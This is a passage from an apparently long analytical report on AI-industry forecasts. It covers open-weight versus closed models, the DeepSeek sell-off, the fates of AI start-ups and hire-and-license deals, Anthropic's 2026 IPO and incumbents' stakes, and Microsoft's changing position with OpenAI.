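Patel and Ahmad wrote above the memo that they and the other researchers they had asked disagreed with it. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told The Verge that July that he also disagreed with its conclusions and expected Google's researchers to keep making breakthroughs. But Willison, a software developer, called it the most interesting writing on language models he had seen in a while.

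### The DeepSeek sell-off

In January 2025 investors made much the same forecast. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had released R1, an open-weight model that reasoned through problems step by step. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, it rivalled OpenAI's o1 at a thirtieth of the cost. Investors reasoned that if a small firm could match the leaders for a few million dollars, the leaders' enormous purchases of chips would give them no advantage and might soon stop. On 27 January Nvidia's shares fell by about 17%, wiping out roughly $589 billion of its market value, then the largest one-day loss for any company.

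The figure of a few million dollars came from DeepSeek's technical report on an earlier model, V3. Training V3 took 2.788 million hours of chip time, which DeepSeek priced at an assumed rent of $2 an hour, for a total of $5.576 million. This total covered one successful training run, and DeepSeek said in the report that it excluded earlier research and trial experiments. It also excluded salaries, the price of buying the chips, and the extra training that turned V3 into R1, which DeepSeek later said cost about $294,000. Investors were comparing the cost of a single run with the whole budgets of American companies.

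Spending on chips then rose. Three days before the sell-off, Meta had said it would invest $60–65 billion in 2025, mostly for AI. Its plan for 2026 was $125–145 billion, according to Matsuoka's *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030* (2026). Nvidia later recovered its losses. If losing its customers' spending would have halved Nvidia's value, a 17% fall implied that investors thought this loss was 34 percentage points more likely than they had the day before. Cloutier and colleagues add that hardly anyone used R1 for economically valuable work, so the market was reacting to test results.

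The alarm returned in July 2026, when the Chinese start-up Moonshot announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) described the reaction in Silicon Valley and Washington. But this time Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was publicly defending open models, which also need the chips that Nvidia sells. *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* (Krikorian, 2026) recounts that Huang shared a letter from 35 companies, including Microsoft, that warned the US government not to restrict open models too much.

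### How far behind open models are

On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, also from Moonshot. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that the first publicly available closed model to reach its score on a combined index was Claude Fable 5.1, 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights in November, and it grew by a day every day because no better open model appeared. Measuring the lag on release day therefore understates how far behind open models are between releases.

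| Open-weight model | Released | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | July 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | November 2026 | 64 |
| Ergo (Amazon) | December 2026 | 175 |

These lags do not shrink steadily. Epoch AI avoided the release-day problem by averaging over every day from January to late May 2026, and found a lag of four months. It had found a lag of three months for 2023 to October 2025. Its method favors open models, because it counts one as having caught up if the older closed model is not significantly better. When Epoch AI required the open model to score higher, the lag was six months.

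The gap between open and closed models may be longer than six months. According to Epoch AI, open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them to the public ones. Epoch AI also says that developers of closed models do not always release their best ones. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, found that open models were four to six months behind on nine public tests and eight to ten months behind on eight private ones. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that a UK government institute put the lag in cybersecurity at four to seven months.

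### A third of the use and 4% of the revenue

Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, reported in July 2026 that open models accounted for about a third of AI use but 4% of the revenue. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, has described the report as partly advocacy, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The 4% figure doesn't help Mozilla's case, which is some reason to trust it.

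The one-third figure is less certain. Business Standard (2026) traces a similar figure to OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many companies' models. Open models handled nearly a third of its tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, by late 2025. OpenRouter's data excludes people who use ChatGPT directly and companies that buy straight from Anthropic. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* also cites Mozilla's report but gives the open share as 20% of tokens. On another service for developers, run by Vercel, open models reached 56% in August 2026, according to Kitson (2026), in *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*.

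If open models have a third of the tokens and 4% of the revenue, closed models earn roughly twelve times as much per token (0.96 ÷ 0.667 = 1.44 for closed models, against 0.04 ÷ 0.333 = 0.12 for open ones). If the open share of tokens is 20%, closed models earn roughly six times as much. List prices give a similar ratio. 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), a Chinese news report, lists a million tokens of output at $4.40 from the open model GLM-5.2 and $50 from Claude Fable 5.

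Revenue also understates how useful open models are, because a company can run one on its own machines without paying any AI developer, and that use adds nothing to the 4%.

### How the memo scores

Sernau set no deadline, so the forecast can't be conclusively proved wrong, but it had not come true by December 2026, three and a half years later. The best public models were closed, and customers were paying huge sums for them. Cloutier and colleagues estimate that by August, Anthropic alone was earning at a rate of more than $65 billion a year.

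Some of the reasoning was sound. A lag of three to six months means that secrets leak and competitors copy new methods quickly. Sernau was also right that many people would build on open models. 凤凰网 reports that developers have made more than 170,000 models from Alibaba's Qwen.

But those small adaptations did not produce a model that could lead. The open developers who came closest to the leaders did so by building giant models, which Sernau had thought would slow their owners down. Kimi K3, for example, has about 200 times as many parameters as Vicuna. Like the other leading open models, it came from a company that trains large models.

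### Why the money stayed with the leaders

Small differences in reliability become large on long tasks. Suppose one model makes a fatal mistake in 1% of steps and another in 2%. On a ten-step task, they succeed 90% and 82% of the time, and many customers would choose whichever is cheaper. On a hundred-step task, they succeed 37% and 13% of the time. An average over many short tests would hide most of this difference.

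Real gaps between open and closed models also vary by task. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 88.3 on a test of command-line work, almost level with the 88.8 of a leading closed model. On professional knowledge work, though, Claude Fable 5 led Kimi K3 by 92 Elo points, which on the usual Elo scale means winning about 63% of direct comparisons. The difference was larger on a test of finding several facts in a million-token text, where Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and DeepSeek's V4-Pro scored 41%.

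Free models are also costly to run. Matsuoka estimates that GLM-5.2 needs about 750 gigabytes of memory, or roughly ten of Nvidia's H100 chips, whereas the memo's example was a model on a phone. Companies that own older, paid-off chips can supply that computing at less than a third of a newcomer's cost. Of the developers who answered Mozilla's survey, 79% used open models, but only 51% had put one into a finished product or service, compared with 63% for closed models. They complained more often about infrastructure costs (27%) than about poor performance (17%).

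This fits Teece's theory about complementary assets. Chips are one such asset for open models, so a free model can be good business for Microsoft, Amazon or Google, which rent out chips. Krikorian thinks the software around the model matters more, because it controls what the model can see, remember and do, and customers find it hard to leave. Cloutier and colleagues, for example, still used Fable 5 for their daily work even though Kimi K3 beat it on their own tests, partly because of Anthropic's products and partly because tests predict real work imperfectly.

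The leading developers also keep releasing better models. After OpenAI released the first version of o1 in September 2024, open models took 8.5 months to match it, by the same SemiAnalysis tests. They matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, in 4.8 months. But the leading developers had gone from releasing a model every 120 days to one every 51, so open models were about two releases behind in the first case and nearly three in the second. Each release may now be a smaller improvement, so open models did not necessarily fall further behind in ability. Still, by the time a customer could get Opus 4.5's abilities for free, the leading developers were already selling a better model.

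Prices fall quickly once others have copied a model. Business Standard reports that GPT-4-level performance cost $0.40 per million tokens in 2026, down from about $20 three years earlier. Sernau was right that nobody can charge much for a model that others can match, but the leading companies have made their money in the months before others catch up.

### The case that the forecast is early

Open models could take revenue from closed ones once they are good enough for most paid work, even if the best closed models remain better. A model that is good enough to sort invoices will still be good enough when better models appear. Matsuoka, a computer scientist at the Japanese research institute RIKEN, expects the market to divide. A minority of customers would pay a premium for the best closed models, while open models would handle routine work at prices the closed ones could not match. He thinks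 the premium part could plausibly account for 10–20% of tokens. As training costs rise, that might be too small a share to fund the next model. He gives a 25% chance to a "commoditization crash", in which much of the new infrastructure fails to earn back its cost.

Vercel's figures support this view: the average price per token fell by 23% in the month that open models passed half of its tokens. An OpenRouter study is evidence against it. Cutting a model's price by 10% raised its use by only 0.5–0.7% in that study, according to BestHub's *What 1,000 Trillion Tokens Reveal About the Rise of Open‑Source LLMs*, so most customers evidently cared more about quality. But the study included models that are now old, and the response to a 10% discount is weak evidence of what customers do when a rival costs 90% less.

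The early case also relies on the second step in Christensen's theory, in which a product improves beyond what ordinary customers need. That step was rare even among Christensen's own examples. It had not clearly happened in AI by late 2026, since many customers were paying for more capable models when they could have had GPT-4's abilities for almost nothing.

Mozilla compared open and closed models by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long the tasks would take a person. Closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long, but the length was doubling every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued from September 2026, open models would catch up in about 11 months, in the summer of 2027.

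An earlier extrapolation is a reason for caution. In mid-2026, a line through one benchmark's results showed open models' lag reaching zero around 3 December. Even Doubleword's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (2026) was sceptical of that date, and on that day Raschka measured a lag of 93 days.

The prices of closed models are a better guide to whether the forecast is coming true than how far open models lag behind them. If open models take over routine work while the leading companies still charge six to twelve times as much per token for the rest, those companies can keep most of the revenue even as their share of use shrinks. The forecast will start to come true if that premium collapses. OpenAI and Anthropic would then be at greater risk than Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which could still earn money by renting out the chips that run the free models.

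## The forecast that new model companies would become the new giants

In 2022 and 2023 investors put billions of dollars into start-ups that trained their own AI models, hoping that some would grow as large as Google or Microsoft, but most did not. Three of the best known lost their leaders to Microsoft, Amazon and Google within 18 months of raising large sums. However, OpenAI and Anthropic became two of the most valuable companies in the world, which is the strongest evidence against the claim that the incumbents won.

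### What investors expected

Seven weeks after ChatGPT appeared, Bornstein, Appenzeller and Casado (2023) set out the view of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz in *Who Owns the Generative AI Platform?*. They divided the market into applications, models, and the infrastructure (chips and cloud services) that both run on. Infrastructure companies were taking most of the money. Application companies spent roughly 20–40% of their revenue on running and adapting models, and model companies paid about half of theirs to cloud providers. Bornstein and his colleagues therefore guessed that 10–20% of all revenue in generative AI went to cloud providers. Start-ups that trained models also spent up to 80–90% of their early funding with these providers.

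Bornstein and colleagues doubted that any model company could stay ahead, because all of them trained models of similar design on similar data. Anthropic, Cohere and Character.AI were already approaching OpenAI's level. The leaders' advantages were capital, scarce researchers and data from their own users, but the three investors did not know whether these would last. They expected "many, many players" at every layer, though they also thought OpenAI could become a massive business.

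By August 2023 Andreessen Horowitz was more confident about newcomers. In *The Economic Case for Generative AI and Foundation Models*, Casado and Wang (2023) wrote that earlier kinds of AI had mostly enriched incumbents such as Google and Meta, and that start-ups had begun to seriously threaten those companies' profits only with generative AI. Eight days later, in *The Race to Capture Value*, Lauten and George (2023) compared AI with the moves to personal computers, the internet and the cloud, each of which had produced new winners. The firm had money at stake in these predictions. It had led a funding round for Character.AI that March and later invested in Mistral.

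The firm had forecast that many companies would share the market and that some newcomers would be strong enough to hurt the incumbents. One forecast could prove right and the other wrong.

### Six start-ups and what became of them

| Start-up | Large early funding round | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Inflection | $1.3 billion, June 2023 | Microsoft hired almost all of its staff in March 2024 |
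| Adept | $350 million, March 2023 | Amazon hired its leaders in June 2024 |
| Character.AI | $150 million, March 2023 | Google hired its founders in August 2024 |
| Stability AI | $101 million, October 2022 | Its founder left in March 2024 and new investors rescued it that June |
| Cohere | $270 million, June 2023 | It signed a merger agreement with Germany's Aleph Alpha in September 2026 |
| Mistral | €105 million, June 2023 | It was still independent in 2026, with a valuation of over €21 billion |

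These six rounds total about $2.3 billion, more than half of it for Inflection. In January 2023 Microsoft reportedly committed $10 billion to OpenAI alone, so by comparison the six companies were short of money from the start.

These companies lacked more than money. Character.AI, which let people chat with invented characters, had millions of users but earned little from them. After Google hired its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, Character.AI largely stopped training its own large models and built on other companies' open models. Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, later helped lead Google's work on Gemini. Adept had the good idea, very early, of building an AI that would operate ordinary software by clicking and typing as a person does. In late 2026 a tester who disliked much of OpenAI's newest model still praised its ability to do this.

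Stability AI had the most popular open image generator of 2022, Stable Diffusion, but, as Bornstein and colleagues noted, it gave its main models away. Anyone could host them, including companies that had paid nothing towards the training. Stability AI's computing bills exceeded its revenue, and under new management it moved towards tools for film, music and advertising companies.

Cohere and Mistral survived by selling sovereign AI rather than the best model. Sovereign AI is the industry's term for systems that a government or company can run under its own control, without depending on an American technology giant. Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* announced €3 billion in new funding, led by Samsung, and named Airbus, ASML and HSBC among more than 125 large customers. According to Mistral, the main question in the first years of generative AI was who could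 build the most powerful model, and customers now care more about control. That is a reasonable reading of its market, but Mistral is behind the leaders and so has an interest in arguing it.

Cohere's merger shows that a company can reach a high valuation while its revenue stays small. *Cohere and Aleph Alpha agree to merge in reported $20B deal* (Deutscher, 2026) put Cohere's 2025 revenue at $240 million. Anthropic took in that much about every 32 hours in the third quarter of 2026. But investors had valued Cohere at $7 billion in September 2025, and the merged company will reportedly be worth $20 billion. That is more than 80 times Cohere's 2025 revenue, although Aleph Alpha adds some revenue. The German retailer Schwarz Group planned to invest €500 million, and a group backed by the Canadian government was considering another $3 billion. Some of the valuation probably reflects how much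 governments want a supplier of their own.

### Hiring a company without buying it

Inflection, Adept and Character.AI all stopped trying to build leading models when they signed hire-and-license deals, in which a large company hires a start-up's leaders and licenses its technology without buying the start-up. The other two deals followed the pattern of Inflection's deal with Microsoft.

1. The start-up reaches a point where it can't expect to pay for the next model. Inflection had $1.3 billion from investors that included Microsoft itself, but its chatbot, Pi, was free and had only about a million daily users.
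2. The large company hires the people. On 19 March 2024 Microsoft announced that it had hired several Inflection employees, including two co-founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan. Suleyman took charge of Microsoft's AI products for consumers.
3. The large company pays for a licence. Microsoft's was non-exclusive, so Inflection could go on using its own models. Press reports put the total payment at about $650 million.
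4. The start-up uses the payment to compensate its investors. Inflection's reportedly got back somewhat more than they had put in, and they kept their shares.
5. The remaining company carries on under new managers. Inflection stopped competing for consumers and turned to business customers.

Microsoft got an experienced team at once, without taking on Inflection's debts or unwanted contracts. In the United States, companies must notify the government of a large acquisition and wait before they complete it, but people can change jobs the same week. Inflection's researchers got access to far more computing power, and its investors avoided a likely loss. Employees who are not hired in such a deal may do badly, because they own shares in a company that has lost its best people.

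Competition authorities had reason to worry, because an incumbent that can remove a rival by hiring its staff can escape the reviews meant to stop it from buying rivals. In Britain the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) investigated the Inflection deal. The CMA's *Summary of phase 1 decision* found that Microsoft had hired almost all of Inflection's team, and concluded that the hiring and the licence together counted as a merger under British law. Silicon UK's *CMA Halts Probe Into Microsoft’s Inflection AI Staff Hiring* quotes the CMA's broader view that "acquiring a team with relevant know-how – even without further assets" might be enough for a deal to count as a merger.

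The CMA then cleared the deal on 4 September 2024. *CMA clear Microsoft’s hiring of former Inflection employees after phase 1 review*, by the economics consultancy CRA, gives two reasons: many other companies were developing such models, and Inflection had put little competitive pressure on them. Both were reasonable on the evidence of 2024. But a struggling start-up will nearly always pass this test, because it wants a deal precisely because it is weak. A regulator that judges each deal separately could clear them all and still end up with far fewer independent developers.

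The deals continued and grew larger. In July 2025 Google hired the leaders of Windsurf, which made a coding tool, and licensed its technology for a reported $2.4 billion. That December Nvidia reached a similar agreement with Groq, a chip start-up, for a reported $20 billion.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic got past the same barriers

A company that trains large models has to pay for the training before it can sell the models, find customers who will pay more than the models cost to run, and keep its researchers from leaving for richer employers. The start-ups that failed as independent developers could usually pay for training for a while, but then had trouble finding profitable customers and keeping their researchers.

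OpenAI found the money it needed early. Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019, three years before ChatGPT, and went on to commit about $13 billion in all. ChatGPT then attracted customers without a phone maker or browser company sending them. In February 2023 OpenAI began selling a better version for $20 a month. Huxiu's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026) reports that ChatGPT passed 100 million paying users on 2 December 2026. If each of them paid $20 a month, they would bring in $24 billion a year, about half of OpenAI's revenue, though the real figure depends on how many have cheaper or more expensive plans.

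OpenAI came close to failing on the third requirement. On 17 November 2023 its board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Within days Microsoft had offered Altman a job leading a new research group, with jobs for his OpenAI colleagues, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had threatened to follow him. If they had gone, Microsoft would have acquired the leading AI developer by hiring its staff, four months before it did much the same with Inflection. The board gave way and Altman returned. OpenAI stayed independent partly because its staff preferred to stay if he came back.

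Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and in 2023 they were telling investors that the companies with the best models would soon pull away from the rest. Its chatbot never had nearly as many users as ChatGPT, so it sold mainly to businesses, and especially to programmers, who pay well for a model that makes fewer mistakes. Amazon and Google both invested from 2023, and Anthropic could use one supplier as leverage against the other, which OpenAI could not do at first because it was tied to Microsoft.

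The incumbents also brought Anthropic customers. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*, reports that about 44% of Anthropic's revenue between January and September 2026 came through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, up from 11% in 2023. Anthropic's revenue over those nine months was about $33 billion, so about $15 billion came through the clouds and about $18 billion came directly. Without any cloud sales, Anthropic would still have been much larger than Cohere or Mistral, and some of the cloud customers would presumably have bought from it directly.

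Two successes are too few to separate skill from luck. OpenAI released ChatGPT as a research preview and did not expect its popularity. Anthropic concentrated on code before anyone could know that coding would become the most profitable early use of AI. Unlike Inflection, both companies had a large group of customers who would pay for a better model, and that revenue helped persuade investors to fund the next one.

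### Revenue at the end of 2026

Anthropic's revenue grew about twelvefold in a year, from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17 billion in the same quarter of 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Huxiu puts the 2026 figure at 1.7 times OpenAI's revenue for the quarter, which would make OpenAI's about $10 billion. Anthropic appears to count the full price of sales made through cloud companies and to record their fees as a cost. If OpenAI counts only what it receives from its partners, the true gap is smaller.

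| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, Q3 2026 | about $10 billion | $17 billion |
| Growth on the previous quarter | about 50% | 47% |
| Operating loss, Q3 2026 | $13.5 billion | $0.57 billion |

Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. At 47% a quarter, revenue would still more than quadruple in a year (1.47⁴ ≈ 4.7). But growth also slowed in dollars, from about $6.8 billion in the second quarter to $5.4 billion in the third. Price cuts and discounts took away about $600 million between the two quarters, Nolan reports, and Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million. It blamed the loss mainly on computing power that it had to rent at short notice. Without $2 billion in charges for a programme that matches its employees' donations, it would have made a profit.

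The quarter's net loss of $23.3 billion looks far worse but means little for the business. Investors such as Amazon had lent Anthropic money through convertible notes, which the lender can exchange for shares at a fixed price. When a company becomes more valuable, the shares it owes do too, and accounting rules treat that increase as a loss. Much of the quarter's loss came from Anthropic's own rise in value.

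OpenAI's revenue stopped growing in the autumn. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that revenue was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November, the same as two months earlier and some 20% below the company's target. OpenAI had hoped to finish the year at $70 billion or more. GPT-6.2, released in November, ties for the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index but has sold poorly. Early testers complained about it, and Huxiu reports that it took 5.9% of spending on access to models, compared with 23.9% for GPT-6 at the same stage.

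OpenAI's $50 billion figure is not directly comparable with audited revenue because it combines earnings from active subscriptions with a projection of how much customers will use its products over a year (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*). Two months of flat revenue are also little evidence of a trend. ChatGPT's annualized advertising revenue rose from $2 billion to $3 billion, but that was only about 6% of the total.

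OpenAI's losses are a greater danger to it than two slow months. Its operating loss in the third quarter was larger than all of Anthropic's operating losses since Anthropic's founding combined, according to Landymore. OpenAI expected to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026, 80% more than it had planned at the start of the year, and $40 billion in 2027. A person familiar with its finances told Forlini that it had $130 billion on its balance sheet. If all of that were available to spend, it would last about three years at the 2027 rate. OpenAI is unlikely to run out of money soon, but it can't keep losing this much without new investors, who were hesitating. By early November it had raised only about $11 billion of a round it had already cut from $30 billion to $20 billion.

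### Anthropic's public offering

Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026. It had planned to sell 825 million at $70–78 each. *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that demand was strong enough for the company and some existing shareholders to sell 980 million at $83, even though some investors feared an AI bubble and tougher regulation. The sale raised about $81 billion, more than any earlier offering. The shares first traded at $111.50, which briefly valued the company at $2 trillion. They closed at $97.17, for a value of about $1.75 trillion, according to *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (ABC News, 2026). By 4 December they were 45% above the offer price, which implies a value of about $2.2 trillion.

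OpenAI has no public share price and plans to list its shares in 2027. Until then, its valuation depends on a few negotiations with large investors, many of whom also sell it chips or computing power. Investors valued it at $852 billion in a funding round that closed in March 2026, but the company has since lowered the valuation it is seeking in its newest round.

At $1.5 trillion, Anthropic was worth about 22 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. Investors who pay that much expect years of rapid growth and good profits. If price cuts continue and customers become content with cheaper models, the company could lose much of its value while keeping all its customers.

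### xAI and a founder's money

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018, started xAI in 2023. The company did not need a cloud company's backing because Musk was among the richest people in the world and could raise billions from investors who had profited from Tesla and SpaceX. Its chatbot, Grok, reached users through X, formerly Twitter, which Musk also owned. In July 2025, two years after xAI's launch, Grok 4 briefly led a widely used index of model quality.

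xAI then became part of larger companies in two steps. It merged with X in March 2025, and SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite company, bought the result in February 2026. SpaceX sold shares to the public that June and raised about $75 billion. ABC News put its value at $2.1 trillion after the first day and at about $1.95 trillion in November. The AI business now has access to the profits of a satellite internet service and to public shareholders' money.

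Outside investors supplied much of xAI's money, but few other founders could have raised that much for a company with so little revenue, or had another of their own companies buy it. Inflection had well-connected founders and $1.3 billion, and it lasted less than two years as a maker of leading models. Musk's money kept xAI competing for longer, but xAI had not caught up with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google by December 2026.

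SpaceX's value is also poor evidence about AI start-ups. The February deal valued xAI at $250 billion and the rest of SpaceX at $1 trillion, so rockets and satellites made up four fifths of the combined company's value. Nobody has priced the AI part separately since the merger.

### What the incumbents own

Microsoft, Amazon and Google all own parts of the entrants.

| Incumbent | Entrant | Share of the company | Money put in |
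|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | OpenAI | about 27%, October 2025 | about $13 billion committed from 2019 |
| Amazon | Anthropic | 14.6%, November 2026 | about $18 billion from 2023 |
| Google | Anthropic | 13.4%, November 2026 | about $33 billion from 2023 |

Later share sales will have reduced Microsoft's percentage of OpenAI. The technology companies' other holdings in model companies increasingly overlap. Amazon agreed in February 2026 to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI. Microsoft agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and later bought shares in a separate $26 billion sale to Anthropic's suppliers at the time of the public offering. According to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026), Google and Nvidia each bought $10 billion of the shares in that sale, so Microsoft and the four other buyers bought at most $6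 billion between them.

At $83 a share, Amazon's stake in Anthropic was worth about $161 billion and Google's about $147 billion. Their combined paper gain was roughly $260 billion. Amazon's stake would rise to 23.6% if it converted its remaining notes.

The percentages and dollar figures don't quite match. Amazon's 14.6% of a $1.5 trillion company would be $219 billion, not $161 billion. The percentages are evidently based only on existing shares, while the $1.5 trillion presumably includes shares that noteholders and employees can claim later. Amazon and Google together owned about 21% of Anthropic if those later shares are included.

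### Independent rivals or insurance

These holdings could mean that the entrants remain independent rivals that happened to take money from incumbents. They could also mean that the incumbents were buying insurance, so that if AI start-ups ruined their business, they would at least own part of the start-ups.

Microsoft's first investment in OpenAI does look like insurance, but against Google, a stronger incumbent, rather than against a start-up. Emails that came out in the American case against Google show that Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, was very worried in June 2019 about how far Microsoft had fallen behind Google in AI. Microsoft invested the following month.

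The stakes appear to give Google and Microsoft little insurance against displacement. If Anthropic took enough business from Google to halve Alphabet's value of $3.3 trillion, and every dollar lost reappeared in Anthropic's market value, Google would lose $1.65 trillion. It owns about 10% of Anthropic on the larger count of shares, so it would get back about $165 billion. If OpenAI took the business instead, the Anthropic shares would not offset any of the loss. Microsoft would recover more with its 27% of OpenAI, but still only about a quarter of such a loss.

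The holdings also leave Amazon and Google more exposed to a sharp fall in demand for AI, because they would lose cloud revenue while the value of their Anthropic shares collapsed. Amazon's private investments, chiefly its Anthropic stock, added $62.9 billion to its reported gains between January and September 2026, according to Lichtenberg. A fall in Anthropic's value could turn such gains into losses.

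The shares also give Amazon and Google no vote. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a non-voting class of stock, held mainly by business partners. A company organised by the seven co-founders has 50.1% of the votes on most matters. A separate trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, can choose a majority of the directors. Neither Amazon nor Google can order Anthropic to stop competing with it, and a hire-and-license deal would need the founders' consent.

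Competition authorities have looked for influence that does not depend on votes. British law recognises three levels of control, and the lowest, "material influence", is the ability to affect another company's commercial policy. The law firm Weil notes that contracts as well as shares can create it. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) decided that Microsoft had no such influence over Mistral, in which it had invested €15 million. In March 2025 the CMA ended its *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023), finding that Microsoft had gained material influence over OpenAI in 2019 but had never taken control.

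The best argument against calling Anthropic fully independent is in its own filing. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are at once its investors, customers, distributors and competitors, and Anthropic describes the resulting conflicts of interest as "difficult to fully anticipate or mitigate". The three companies can see Anthropic's prices and terms on their cloud platforms, and might put their own needs first when computing power is short. Lina Khan, who opened an inquiry into such deals as chair of the Federal Trade Commission, the American competition regulator, told Axios in November 2026 that the companies' stakes created the deep conflicts that regulators had feared.

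An ordinary commercial motive explains the investments better than either reading. Amazon put about $18 billion into Anthropic, and Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon over ten years. By funding a start-up's growth, a cloud company can create a very large customer, and it also gains if its shares in the start-up rise. The entrants decide for themselves what to build and whom to compete with, but they depend on the incumbents for computing hardware and, in Anthropic's case, for nearly half of its sales.

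### How the forecast scores

The forecast was wrong about core businesses, since by December 2026 none of the five incumbents had lost its main business to a model start-up. Amazon, Google and Microsoft were also earning money from the start-ups' growth. OpenAI and Anthropic together took in about $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026, while Google's search advertising alone brought in $63 billion and was still growing. Customers were mostly paying the start-ups for things the incumbents had not sold before, such as an assistant that writes software.

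The forecast correctly predicted that newcomers would lead technically, but it overestimated how many would. New entrants have the two highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bornstein and colleagues expected many players and doubted that anyone could hold a lead, but only three developers are at the front, and one of them is Google. Their list of what the leaders had (capital, researchers and user data) was a better guide to the outcome than their forecast, though they did not expect capital to matter so much that start-ups with a few hundred million dollars would drop out within two years.

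The forecast was also right about market value, at least for now. After its first day of trading, Anthropic was worth more than Meta. But an investor who bought only one of the eight start-ups in early 2023 would have had poor odds, because only two became giants. One in four also overstates the odds for start-ups in general, because most of the hundreds that entered the market are too obscure to appear on any list.

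Venture investors can do well at such odds. The cheaper of Amazon's notes convert into Anthropic shares at about $2.09 each, and at a price of $83 those shares were worth almost 40 times as much. An investor who put $1 into each of the eight on similar terms, and lost everything on the other seven, would have turned $8 into almost $40. A venture firm could expect most of the start-ups it praised to fail and still have good reason to invest in all of them.

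## Forecasts for Microsoft, Apple, Amazon and Meta

In *AI and the Big Five*, published on Stratechery in January 2023, Ben Thompson made a forecast for each incumbent while venture investors were betting on newcomers. He reviewed those forecasts in June 2025.

Thompson argued from history that start-ups do not win every change in computing. The personal computer ruined most of the older computer makers, and the internet produced new companies such as Google and Facebook. But Amazon, Microsoft and Google were already successful when they built most of the cloud, and Apple and Google came to dominate mobile phones. The disruptors were new to their markets, but some were large companies that used an existing business to enter. By the spring of 2023, after Google's developer conference, he was even more confident, arguing that AI would strengthen all the big technology companies and that their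 real opponent would be open source (Stratechery, 2023).

Thompson set no deadlines and warned that such changes take a decade or longer, so the outcomes as of December 2026 are provisional. His reasons are easier to judge, because several depended on contracts and products that have since changed.

### Microsoft

Thompson thought Microsoft was "the best placed of all". OpenAI, which looked likely to join the top technology companies, had to rent its computing power from Azure. Bing earned so little that Microsoft could risk experimenting with it. Microsoft also sold its office software by subscription, so it could add AI and charge more. Many investors came to agree, and in January 2024 Microsoft passed Apple to become the world's most valuable company.

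By June 2025 Thompson was less sure about Microsoft. OpenAI was threatening to complain to competition authorities about the company. Bing had gained little, and start-ups such as Cursor had overtaken GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's assistant for programmers. Microsoft also charged for its office software per employee, so it would lose revenue if AI replaced office workers. Thompson advised Microsoft to keep Azure as the only cloud besides OpenAI's own that sold access to OpenAI's models, even if it had to give up many of its other rights.

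Microsoft lost that privilege within a year, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026), a research firm that follows the company. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI arranged to run some of its services on Google's cloud. In February 2026, OpenAI made AWS the only outside cloud to distribute Frontier, its platform for managing teams of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision). Microsoft hinted that it might dispute the AWS deal but took no legal action.

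The two companies signed new terms in April 2026. Microsoft keeps a licence to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI may sell all its products through any cloud. Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of its revenue, while OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its own until 2030, up to a cap. OpenAI's models reached Google Cloud in October, making them available on all three big American clouds, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Models Are Now On All Three Major US Cloud Platforms* (2026).

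Azure's revenue still rose 48% in the third quarter of 2026, and Microsoft's total revenue rose 19% to $92.3 billion, according to Herrera (2026) in *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending*. Demand for computing power was so strong that Microsoft struggled to supply both its partners and its own researchers.

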